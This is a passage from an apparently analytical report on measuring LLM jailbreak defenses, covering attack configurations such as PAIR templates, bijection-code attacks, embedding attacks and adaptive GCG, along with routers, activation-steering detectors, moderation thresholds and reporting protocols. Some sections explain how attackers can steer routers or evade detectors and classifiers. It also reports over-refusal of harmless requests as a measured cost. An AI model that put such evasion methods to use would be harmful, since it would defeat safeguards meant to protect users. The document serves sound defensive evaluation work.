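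A developer can also test the wrong configuration by accident. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because of a "misconfiguration" in the earlier evaluation. OpenAI noted the correction in the card's change log but did not explain the error there.

### The attacker's settings

The settings of an attack can also strongly affect the results. For example, OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from automated attackers instructed to break earlier models, so OpenAI points out that those models' lower scores are expected. These prompts probably make Astra's improvement look larger than prompts designed to break Astra would. OpenAI also ran attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt.

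Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers on jailbreaks should report results for all the attack settings they tried. They propose two measures. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* shows how far the best setting is above the average:

Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

It is 0 if every setting works equally well and close to 1 if only one of many settings works. *Union Coverage* is the share of prompts that at least one setting breaks:

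Union Coverage = prompts broken by at least one setting / all prompts tested

Maple and colleagues tested both measures on PAIR, which comes with three templates for prompting the attacking model, each using a different kind of persuasion. They ran each template for one, two and three rounds of rewriting on 100 harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that jailbroke Mistral-7B. The last row is calculated from the three success rates and is not a result from the paper.

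| Template | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 19 | 42 | 53 |
| Logical appeal | 17 | 31 | 55 |
| Authority endorsement | 24 | 47 | 69 |
| At least one template | 48 | 75 | 88 |
| Expected if successes were independent | 49 | 79 | 93 |

The best single setting reaches 69% and the mean of the nine results is 39.7%, so the Variant Sensitivity Measure is (69 − 39.7) / 69, or 0.425. Union Coverage is 88%, 19 points above the best single setting. This difference is the attacker's version of the tuning gap, with each prompt as a condition, but an attacker can achieve the higher figure by trying all three templates.

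Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates complement each other because they break different prompts. But using three templates also gives the attacker three tries at each prompt, and the combined results are close to what three independent tries would produce. Running the best template three times might therefore do about as well. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it ran each template only once per prompt at each number of rounds. The 88% result is still a real threat for an attacker with that many tries, but it doesn't prove that using different templates matters more than repeating one.

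The results for a second attack, bijection learning, show a weakness in the Variant Sensitivity Measure. The attacker teaches the model a letter code through examples, then makes a harmful request in that code. Maple and colleagues tried 36 combinations of how many letters the code leaves unchanged and how many examples the model sees.

| Model | Best setting | Mean of 36 | Union Coverage | Variant Sensitivity Measure |
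|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.864 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.842 |

On Mistral-7B, the best setting leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so by the paper's definition it doesn't encode the request. The mean is low largely because most codes rarely worked. With only the six settings that leave all letters unchanged, the mean would have been 65.7% and the measure would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.19. An evaluator can therefore make an attack look more or less sensitive by adding or removing settings that don't work.

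Union Coverage also depends on which settings the evaluator tries, but adding a useless one can't change it. It is more relevant to a defender, since attackers have no reason to use an average setting. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is more useful for comparing attacks. If two attacks have the same best result, the one with the lower sensitivity value probably takes less searching to find settings that work well.

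Maple and colleagues agree that the success rate of an attack's best setting is worth reporting, but argue that it understates what an attacker can do because it misses prompts that only other settings break. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best bijection setting breaks 17% of prompts, while all 36 settings together break 43%. A developer who fixed only the prompts broken by the best setting would leave most of the vulnerable prompts unprotected.

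### When the ranking of defenses reverses

A single attack setting can also favor one defense over another. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) compared four defenses that retrain a model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal activity. Two were existing methods, circuit breakers and RepBend, and two were versions of their own method, Triplet. One version of Triplet also trained the model against simulated attacks on its internal activity.

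They attacked Llama 3 8B with six configurations of an *embedding attack*, which adds numbers directly to the model's internal encoding of a prompt. This requires access to the model itself. The table shows what percentage of 41 harmful requests succeeded, as judged by StrongREJECT.

| Defense | Lowest of six | Highest of six | Mean | At least one of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 73.2 | 53.3 | 90.2 |
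| RepBend | 2.4 | 19.5 | 8.5 | 39.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 | 29.3 |
| Triplet | 0.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Triplet with attack training | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 4.9 |

(The published table appears to swap the headings for success rates and harmfulness scores, so these figures follow the paper's text. The mean of 0.5 fits one success in 205 runs, which suggests that it leaves out one of the six configurations.)

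With one configuration, the attack succeeded 20% of the time against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers. With another, it succeeded 2% of the time against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers. A researcher who tried only one configuration could have concluded that either defense was stronger, depending on which one they chose. The reversal could be chance, since the second comparison is based on only one success against RepBend and five against circuit breakers.

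The choice of judge can reverse the ranking too. The average attack success rate is lower for circuit breakers than for RepBend when StrongREJECT is the judge (6.9% against 8.5%), but higher with the judge from the HarmBench benchmark (38.7% against 24.5%). Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge often counts an answer as harmful because of how it begins, even if the rest is nonsense.

A report should combine results across attacks but not across defenses. If it listed the better result from RepBend and circuit breakers for each of the two configurations above, it would show a 2% attack success rate both times, but an operator can install only one of the two models. An attacker who ran all six configurations would succeed on 39% of requests against RepBend and 29% against circuit breakers.

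Simko and colleagues follow this rule for attacks, but their summary of their method combines results from two versions of the defense. They report that it cuts the success rate of embedding attacks from 29% to 5%, and that of REINFORCE-GCG, an attack that adds text to the prompt, from 14% to 0%. The 5% comes from Triplet with attack training, and the 0% from Triplet without it. The two percentages also come from different judges.

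| Defense | Embedding attacks, StrongREJECT | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench judge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 29.3 | 13.8 | 21.5 |
| Triplet | 12.2 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Triplet with attack training | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Best of each column | 4.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

The tuning gap is about 1.9 points, and both versions of Triplet beat circuit breakers against both attacks, so combining their results doesn't change the main conclusion. But if someone installed the version where embedding attacks succeed 5% of the time, REINFORCE-GCG would succeed 3.8% of the time, not zero.

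## When may a defense use a different setting for each request?

A defense may use a different setting for each request if it selects the setting from information it has before it acts, and if evaluators test the selection rule as part of the defense. The rule can use a harm category that a classifier detects or a user's verified identity, but not the name of the attack, which only the evaluators know. Good selection can recover much of the tuning gap. In a test on seven chatbots, steering towards refusal only when a detector flagged the prompt recovered 19 of the 25 points between the best fixed setting and the upper envelope. But if attackers can influence the selection, the defense may do worse than any fixed setting.

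### What the rule may depend on

Many deployed systems can tell the conditions apart, at least partly. An operator knows which product a message came through and which account sent it, and a classifier can estimate what the message is about. The criticism of per-condition tuning depends on a system being unable to make these distinctions.

A defense may use a different setting for each request if the setting depends only on what the system has observed by the time it must act. The rule for selecting the setting then counts as part of the defense's configuration. An input filter can use the prompt, the account and the conversation so far, and an output filter can also use the chatbot's draft answer. Neither can use the fact that a prompt came from a benchmark's folder of Zulu translations. A filter could use a language detector's guess that the prompt is in Zulu, but evaluators would then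 have to run the detector too and count its mistakes against the defense.

A rule that passes this test can still work badly if it often selects the wrong setting or if an attacker can change the information it uses.

### How often a router has to be right

A *router* is a component that guesses the condition and selects the setting accordingly. Suppose the operator of the invented filter with three settings adds one. The right setting blocks 87.7% of attacks on average, and a wrong one, picked at random from the other two, blocks 50%. If the router is right with probability q whatever the attack, the filter blocks this percentage:

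87.7q + 50(1 − q)

The best single setting averages 65%, so the router does better once q exceeds 15/37.7, or about 40%. That is only slightly better than chance, since a setting picked at random would be right a third of the time.

| How the filter selects its setting | Attacks blocked, mean (%) |
|---|---|
| Router, always right | 87.7 |
| Router, right 80% of the time | 80.1 |
| Best single setting | 65.0 |
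| At random | 62.6 |
| Attacker steers the router to the worst setting | 46.7 |

The last row shows what happens if attackers can control the router. They send attack A to setting 3, attack B to setting 1 and attack C to setting 2, and the filter blocks 50%, 40% and 50% of them, respectively. The average block rate is lower than that of any single setting. Even a router that is right about every other attack loses its advantage over setting 2 if more than 55% of attacks steer it this way.

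The operator can limit the damage by giving the router fewer choices. Suppose it uses setting 1 for attack A and setting 2 for everything else. If the router makes no mistakes, the filter blocks 90%, 85% and 50%, an average of 75%. An attacker who could disguise any attack would bring the average down to 50%.

Evaluators therefore need to test the whole system, including the router, and let attackers target the router as well as the filter. Measuring the two parts separately isn't enough, because the prompts that the router misclassifies may also be the ones that the filter is most likely to miss. The test also needs harmless messages, because the router assigns them an attack setting even though none matches, and the false-positive rate depends on which setting it assigns.

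### A threshold for each harm category

Moderation services give content a separate score for each type of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a classifier that scores every message between 0 and 1 in 13 categories, such as hate, graphic violence and instructions for self-harm. In one example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. A film website could set its thresholds for these two categories at 0.95 and 0.5 and allow the frame, while a children's app could set both at 0.2 and block it. Google's *Safety settings* describes a similar system for Gemini models, with adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks.

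These thresholds pass the test because the classifier produces every score for every message. The operator can apply all 13 thresholds at once and block a message if any score is too high, without knowing the message's category beforehand. The thresholds together are therefore one configuration. Their false positives can add up. If each threshold blocks 0.5% of harmless messages, together they can block as much as 6.5%.

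Evaluators should apply every threshold to every test set. If they test harmless questions about racism with only the hate threshold, they will miss the questions that the violence threshold would block.

A defense can use a separate threshold for each attack type in deployment only if something detects the type. Neither service has a score for Zulu translations or misleading suffixes. Google's jailbreak filter comes closest, but it has only one threshold for all kinds of jailbreak.

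The scores are more reliable for some categories than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists results from September 2024 tests, in which the area under the precision-recall curve (1 for a perfect classifier) was 0.950 for sexual content, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of the difference may come from the test data, since this measure tends to be lower for rarer content. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that developers who rely on the scores may need to recalibrate.

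An attacker can lower a score by rewording a request. But the defense has no router for the attacker to manipulate, so the reworded request has to score below every threshold at once.

### Different products and different users

Google gives the example of a video game developer who may want to allow more dangerous content in the game's dialogue. The developer knows for certain that a message came through the game, and an attacker can't change that. But an attacker can choose which product to use, and could ask a character in the game for instructions for a weapon. Looser settings are therefore easiest to justify when the harm depends on where the content appears, as with threats between fictional characters. Google doesn't let developers adjust some protections, including those for child safety.

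The user's identity matters most when the same request can be harmless or harmful. Anthropic gives the example of penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses. This differs from a crime in who does the work and whether they have authorization, and a classifier can't reliably learn either from the text. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin", which blocks many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through.

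Checking a user's identity gives the system information that the text of the request lacks. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for a working exploit for a published software vulnerability. GPT-5.5 refuses by default but writes the exploit for a verified defender. It refuses when the verified defender asks it to try the exploit on a live server, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model that requires stronger verification, carries out that request.

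The reliability of this method depends on the checks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers of access. Individuals can apply only for the lowest and need government photo identification. Penetration-testing firms that want the middle tier must provide evidence such as an accreditation, and can give access to at most 75 users. The highest tier, for work such as testing power grids, allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews applications with the US government. These checks can establish who the applicants are and what work they do, but not what an approved employee will later ask for. All three tiers still prohibit some uses, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

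To use a higher tier, an attacker would have to deceive the reviewers, take over an approved account or already have access, because rewording a prompt doesn't change the tier. Account security is therefore part of the defense. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval if the account has no qualifying hardware key. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived access keys, even in its lowest tier. A test of a permissive tier should include an attacker who has stolen an account, since that attacker faces the looser safeguards.

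A user's access tier may not be enough to identify the configuration. OpenAI's Daybreak program offers verified users two tiers, Blue and Red. GPT-6 Astra normally keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, but it can refuse less often if their organization also has Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. Approval has no effect until someone turns Daybreak on for the request. A published refusal rate for "verified users" would need to specify the model, the user's and organization's approvals, and whether Daybreak was on.

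### Steering only when a detector fires

Activation steering that is always on makes a model refuse many harmless requests. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a detector that turns it on only for some prompts. Their method has three steps:

1. Compare the model's activations for harmful and harmless example prompts, and find the direction that best separates them.
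2. When a new prompt arrives, measure how closely its activations align with that direction at one layer of the model.
3. If the result is on the harmful side of a threshold, add the refusal direction while the model writes its answer. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

A search selected the combination of layer and threshold that best separated the training prompts. The best threshold varied between models, from below 0.1 for one to 0.4–0.6 for another, but an operator can set it for each model in advance.

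They tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives percentages averaged over the seven models. The last column averages the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts not refused.

| Configuration | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.8 | 1.8 | 71.0 |
| Steering always on | 93.0 | 85.4 | 53.8 |
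| Best of the two rows above | 93.0 | 1.8 | 95.6 |
| Steering when the detector fires | 84.0 | 3.6 | 90.2 |

The version with the detector recovered 19.2 of the 24.6 points in the tuning gap. The other 5.4 points were lost to the detector's mistakes and any inconsistency in the steering itself.

The test was probably easy for the detector. A language model wrote the harmful training prompts as variations on prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the harmful test prompts came from Sorry-Bench itself. The harmless prompts in both training and testing came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, so the results don't show how the detector handles harmless questions that contain alarming words.

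An attacker can influence this detector because the prompt determines the activations. The detector also checks only the prompt, so it can't react if the answer turns harmful later.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a similar defense against an adaptive version of the suffix attack GCG, which was designed to evade the detector as well as jailbreak the model. On Falcon-Mamba, which is not a transformer, the detector fired on all 100 attack prompts, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 15% without the defense. On a transformer, the same attack lowered the detector's scores and weakened the defense.

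In the same experiments, the detector on one model fired on every harmless request that the researchers had wrapped in a jailbreak template, so it was reacting to the template rather than to harm. Attack success rates don't show this problem, and evaluators who wrapped only the harmful prompts would have seen perfect detection.

### Sending some messages to another model

A system can also respond to a risky message by switching models. OpenAI (2025) described a router in ChatGPT that sends sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to models better suited to them. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the head of ChatGPT said that the router works on single messages and that each switch is temporary. The Decoder reported that users found out about a switch only if they asked.

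This router relies only on the conversation, so its value depends both on how often it fails to detect someone in distress and on how well the second model responds. People in distress usually aren't trying to defeat the system, but a user who dislikes the stricter model might learn to phrase messages to avoid it. A test that sends every message from someone in distress straight to the second model would measure neither problem.

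Claude Fable 5 launched with a similar arrangement for risky topics. When its safeguards flagged a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests.

Attackers can try to get past the classifier that makes the switch. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that did so, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that, according to Anthropic, a new classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic already knew about this jailbreak, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks new jailbreaks.

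Many operators also use routers to save money by sending easy questions to cheaper models, and these routers can affect safety even if nobody designed them to. *RerouteGuard* (2026) warns that attackers can manipulate a router into choosing a less secure model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) adds that a router trained on its own past decisions can reinforce its mistakes, and that attackers may be able to plant misleading examples in that data. A router that has passed a test may therefore need another after retraining. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) introduces a router that factors security into its choice of model, but describes it as "not a safety guarantee".

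A router can also choose between guard models. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) compares routers that predict which safety domains a conversation falls under, so that specialized guards can check it. One router has a separate route for safe inputs. An attack misrouted there would presumably skip all the specialized guards, which could be worse than reaching the wrong one.

### A selector with a guarantee

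For small changes to images, researchers can prove limits on an attacker's influence over the selection. In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) combined an accurate network that has no guarantee with a less accurate but robust one protected by randomized smoothing. Their selector uses the robust network when that network gives most of the probability to a few categories, and the accurate network otherwise.

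The selector is itself smoothed. The system makes noisy copies of the image, and each copy votes on which network to use as well as on the image's category. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the vote clearly favors the robust network, the system returns that network's answer. The certified radius is the smaller of two radii, one for the selection and one for the answer.
- If the vote clearly favors the accurate network, the system returns that network's answer with no guarantee.
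- If the vote is too close, the system answers only if the two networks agree, again with no guarantee. Otherwise it abstains.

Suppose the noise level is 0.5, at least 90% of the copies vote for the robust network, and at least 99% agree on the category. The choice of network is guaranteed to stay the same up to a radius of 0.64 and the category up to 1.16, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.64. Both votes use the same noise level for every image, which avoids the problem that invalidates many schemes for choosing a noise level for each image.

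The setting is a confidence threshold, θ. When θ is 0 the system always uses the accurate network, and when it is 1 the system always uses the robust one. These are the results, in percent, on 500 ImageNet photographs at a noise level of 0.5. The last column is the average of accuracy on ordinary images and certified accuracy at radius 1.

| θ | Robust network selected | Ordinary images correct | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1.5 | Average |
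|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.7 |
| 0.1 | 45.0 | 80.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 23.0 | 54.1 |
| 0.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 30.0 | 55.6 |
| 0.3 | 78.0 | 68.8 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 32.8 | 54.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 57.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 49.7 |
| Best of each column | – | 83.4 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 62.8 |

Without a selector, the operator would have to use one of the two networks for every request, and the better one averages 49.7%. The selector raises this to 55.6% at θ = 0.2, which recovers 5.9 of the 13.1 points in the tuning gap.

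Using the selector also works better than lowering the noise level to gain accuracy. Among the single smoothed networks trained with one method, the most accurate classified 63.6% of ordinary images correctly but certified none at radius 2. A combined system classified 66.8% correctly and certified 22.6% of them at radius 2. Some of its accuracy comes from using a stronger network for the images without guarantees, but Horváth and colleagues also found an advantage when both networks had the same design.

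The guarantee covers only images for which the selector clearly chooses the robust network. At θ = 0.1, the other 55% have no certificate, and an attacker who can choose which images to alter would start with those.

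## How should results be reported?

A report on a defense should name one deployable configuration and give its results under every condition, including harmless requests. If the report also shows the best result for each condition, it should label that row and print the tuning gap beside it. Voice biometrics researchers settled much of this years ago, when they decided whether a detector could use a different threshold for each attack. Guidance on AI evaluations now covers many of these practices, such as using separate tuning data, but most of it is about testing a model's capabilities rather than testing a defense.

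### One threshold or many in voice biometrics

A speaker-verification system decides whether a speaker is who they claim to be. Attackers can *spoof* such a system with recorded, converted or synthetic speech, and the ASVspoof challenges compare detectors of spoofed speech.

The usual measure is the *equal error rate*. More than three-quarters of the papers surveyed in *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022) used it. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) defines it as the error at the threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate. Finding that threshold requires the labels of the test data, so every equal error rate uses an oracle threshold.

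The challenges had a sensible defense against tuning on the test set. According to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019), the organizers gave participants labeled attacks for developing their detectors, then an evaluation set without labels, so participants couldn't fit their detectors to the evaluation labels. But participants submitted scores rather than decisions, and the organizers in effect chose the thresholds for them afterwards, using those labels.

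In the first challenge, in 2015, the organizers calculated an equal error rate for each attack and averaged the rates, so each attack had its own threshold. From 2017 they pooled the scores from all the attacks and calculated one rate, so all the attacks shared a threshold.

A hypothetical detector illustrates the effect. It accepts any recording that scores above its threshold. Scores average 4 for genuine speech, 0 for attack A and 2 for attack B, each with a standard deviation of 1. Values in the table are percentages.

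| How the threshold is set | Threshold | Genuine speech rejected | Attack A accepted | Attack B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For attack A alone | 2.00 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 50.0 |
| For attack B alone | 3.00 | 15.9 | 0.1 | 15.9 |
| Pooled, equal numbers of A and B | 2.78 | 11.1 | 0.3 | 21.9 |
| Pooled, 90% A and 10% B | 2.32 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 37.4 |

The 2015 method would report the average of 2.3% and 15.9%, or 9.1%, which no single threshold produces. Pooling equal numbers of the two attacks gives 11.1%. (The average of separate rates isn't always lower than the pooled rate, because equal error rates don't follow the inequality that governs the upper envelope. It still describes a detector with two thresholds.)

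Pooling also has a weakness, because the pooled rate depends on how many recordings the organizers include from each attack. If only a tenth of the test attacks are of type B, the pooled rate falls to 4.7%, although B now gets through 37% of the time. The mix of attacks can therefore change the headline figure more than the detector does. Readers need the acceptance rate for each attack, measured at the pooled threshold.

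Real attacks differ at least as much as these two. In *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), an attack called A04, which joins pieces of recorded speech, raised the equal error rate of a speaker-verification system from 2.43% to 63.02%. Even the weakest attack in the development data more than quadrupled that rate.

The 63.02% figure also understates the danger, because it applies only if the operator has moved the threshold in response to A04, to a point where the system rejects 63% of genuine users. An operator who had set the threshold on attack-free data would reject only 2.43% of them. That threshold is more lenient, so the system would accept at least 63% of the spoofed recordings and probably a good deal more.

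A later challenge combined spoofing detection with speaker verification. *SASV Challenge 2022* (2022) uses a primary error rate that doesn't distinguish ordinary impostors from spoofed recordings, and two secondary rates that each cover one kind of attempt. The challenge paper, *SASV 2022* (2022), describes the secondary rates as results under "extreme conditions", in which one kind of attempt is completely absent. This is a good label, but each of the three rates has its own threshold, so a reader who compares them is again looking at three configurations.

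Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing biometric systems against fakes, testers calculate a separate error rate for each type of fake, such as a printed photograph or a silicone mask, instead of pooling the results. The worst of these rates matters more than the average. Testers also report how often the system rejects genuine users. Laboratories usually test a finished product with its threshold already built in, so one configuration produces all the rates. An evaluation of a jailbreak filter could follow the same pattern, with attack families in place of types of fake.

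Speaker recognition offers a way to measure how much an oracle threshold flatters a system. In the evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute, each system gets a cost:

cost = C_miss × P_target × P_miss + C_fa × (1 − P_target) × P_fa

Here P_miss and P_fa are the two error rates, C_miss and C_fa are the costs of those errors, and P_target is the expected share of recordings that come from the speaker being sought. Evaluators calculate the cost twice. The *minimum cost* uses the best possible threshold, found with the labels, and the *actual cost* uses the threshold the system's developers committed to beforehand.

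Suppose a speaker-recognition system is tested on recordings of which one in 100 comes from the right speaker, and both kinds of error count equally. At the best threshold, the system misses 10% of the right speaker's recordings and wrongly accepts 0.1% of the others, for an overall error rate of 0.20%. At the threshold its developers set, it misses 6% and wrongly accepts 0.5%, for an overall error rate of 0.56%. An operator would therefore see nearly three times as many errors as with the best threshold. With both error rates reported, the developers can see that they should work on the threshold before they work on the detector. Results for jailbreak detectors could be reported the same way, but they rarely are.

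### Checklists and leaderboards in machine learning

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues is the best-known guide to testing defenses against adversarial examples. Its rule of counting the most successful attack on each input also helps readers choose between defenses. Separate averages for each attack can show that defense A is better against one attack and defense B against another, a kind of result that Carlini and colleagues call "not useful".

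Other items concern settings more directly. A defense that rejects suspicious inputs should come with an ROC curve, so that readers can see how the rejection threshold affects ordinary inputs. Developers who believe that raising some constant makes the defense stronger should show that the model is vulnerable when the constant is too low. Attackers should have end-to-end access to the defense, which would include any router.

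The checklist dates from a time when the main worry was weak attacks, and no item on it requires a defense to keep one setting against all the attacks. A researcher could satisfy every item with a separately tuned model for each attack. ROC curves don't prevent per-attack tuning either, since a reader can take the best point from each attack's curve. Marking the deployed threshold on every curve would solve the problem.

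Leaderboards enforce part of the rule. RobustBench ranks image classifiers, and each entry is one trained model. The standard test runs a fixed set of four attacks and counts an image toward the model's score only if the model withstands all four on that image, so a developer can't use a different model for each attack. But there are separate leaderboards for different limits on the attacker, and a team can enter a different model in each. A team could rank first on two of them without having a model that does well on both, as with the specialist digit classifiers.

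HarmBench, a benchmark of automated attacks on language models, gives a success rate for each pairing of attack and model. A reader can look along a model's row to find the attack that succeeds most often. JailbreakBench matches its 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so evaluators can also measure over-refusal with the same defense. Both formats work well for reporting a defense's results if its settings stay the same across the row. Each entry should therefore list the defense's settings as well as its name.

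### Current guidance on AI evaluations

The closest official guidance is a July 2026 document on automated evaluations from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a ten-member group that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The Network says that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings should do so on data "distinct from the set used to report final results", and it calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, and to document whether safeguards were on or off.

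The Network suggests a three-way split as a starting point, in which evaluators look closely at two to five test items, tune on 70–80% of the items, and keep 20–30% for the final result. This makes the result of a small jailbreak test much less precise. At an attack success rate of 20%, keeping only 25 of 100 prompts for the final test doubles the standard error from 4 to 8 percentage points. According to a footnote, the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentage, so evaluators who only have to choose one threshold can probably reserve far more of their prompts for the final test.

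This guidance would cover most of what a defense evaluation needs, but the Network puts safeguard testing outside the document's scope. Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities look for the settings that bring out a model's best performance, because missing an ability would be the dangerous mistake. Taking the maximum over settings is cautious in that case, but in a test of a defense it makes the system look safer than it is. Someone who applied the habits of capability testing to safeguards could tune per condition while following the guidance carefully.

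NIST released the initial public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice that evaluators should "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and its observation that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". Item-level results would let a reader calculate the worst case over attacks for each prompt, but only if all the attacks were run against the same configuration.

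The researchers at Princeton University want NIST to go further and require repeated runs. They tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that the same agent often got different outcomes on the same task. They point out that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably. Likewise, if a filter with a random component misses 20% of attacks, its developers need to know whether it always misses the same ones.

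Official lists of what to publish differ on whether they include settings. For public results from its AI Technology Evaluation program, NIST (2026) promises the dataset, task, model name, metric, scores and their uncertainty. A model's name doesn't identify its configuration, so two rows under one name could have different system prompts. The Canadian government's minimum, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is better on this point because it includes "the model or system being tested and its settings".

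The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* comes closest to addressing defenses. It has five steps, in which the developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they face, lists the safeguards it plans to use in the deployed system, gathers evidence, preferably with outside help, plans regular retests, and judges whether the whole case is sufficient. Listing the planned safeguards before gathering evidence ties the evidence to a real product. But the evidence can come from all the safeguards together or from individual components, and the steps include no rule about thresholds or measuring over-refusal.

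STREAM, a reporting standard first published in 2025, is meant for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, not for comparing a defense's settings. Developers who follow it state which version of the model they tested and which safeguards were active. This would keep readers from mistaking a test without safeguards for a test of the released product.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists filtering, refusal training and phased access among the safety measures it covers. According to the Network, an appendix to the chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. Separately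 tuned results could meet the other two requirements, since another laboratory could reproduce every number, but they would fail this one if presented as the performance of a single deployed system. A regulator would have to argue this, however, because the three terms don't specify how a developer should choose settings.

### A protocol assembled from these sources

The following protocol is a synthesis, and none of the standards above contains all of it.

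1. Before the final test, write down the threat model, the candidate configurations and the rule for choosing between them. Include the model version.
2. Choose the deployable configuration on data that the final test doesn't use.
3. Run that configuration under every condition and report each result, with the number of prompts and attempts. Also report the share of harmful requests that it blocks whichever attack carries them.
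4. Measure over-refusal in the same run, without changing any settings between harmful and harmless prompts.
5. Print the full grid of settings by conditions, including the settings that lost.
6. If the best result for each condition appears anywhere, label it as an upper envelope and print the tuning gap.
7. Test any router as part of the system, count its mistakes, and include attacks aimed at it.

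The second step and the record of losing settings come from the Network, which also recommends preregistration, where researchers agree on their approach before collecting data. The worst case in the third step comes from Carlini and colleagues, and the separate results for each attack follow the biometric standard. The sixth step adapts the comparison of minimum and actual cost used in speaker recognition.

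Here is the protocol filled in for the invented filter with three settings. The single-setting block rates are the same as before, and the other numbers are newly invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A user wants harmful instructions, knows how the filter works, can send any text, and gets one attempt with each attack |
| Candidates | Settings 1, 2 and 3; all three at once; a router that guesses the attack and picks a setting |
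| Selection rule | Highest mean block rate among candidates that block at most 1.5% of harmless messages, with the router scored under attacks aimed at it |
| Tuning data | 1,000 harmful requests in three attack forms and 2,000 harmless messages |
| Test data | Another 1,000 harmful requests in the same three forms and another 2,000 harmless messages |
| Chosen configuration | Setting 2, which averaged 66.1% on the tuning data |

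The results on the test data, in percent, are:

| Configuration | Attack A blocked | Attack B blocked | Attack C blocked | Mean | Requests blocked in all three forms | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 2 (chosen) | 60 | 85 | 50 | 65.0 | 34 | 0.9 |
| Setting 1 | 90 | 40 | 55 | 61.7 | 29 | 1.1 |
| Setting 3 | 50 | 45 | 88 | 61.0 | 31 | 1.3 |
| All three at once | 94 | 91 | 93 | 92.7 | 84 | 2.6 |
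| Router, ordinary attacks | 83.0 | 76.5 | 80.9 | 80.1 | 57 | 1.2 |
| Router, attacks aimed at it | 50 | 40 | 50 | 46.7 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Upper envelope of settings 1 to 3 (not a configuration) | 90 | 85 | 88 | 87.7 | – | – |

Tuning gap for settings 1 to 3: 22.7 points.

The abstract of this imaginary paper should quote the first row. With 1,000 requests, the 95% margins of error are about 3 points for attacks A and C and 2 points for attack B. The figure for harmless messages has a margin of about 0.4 points.

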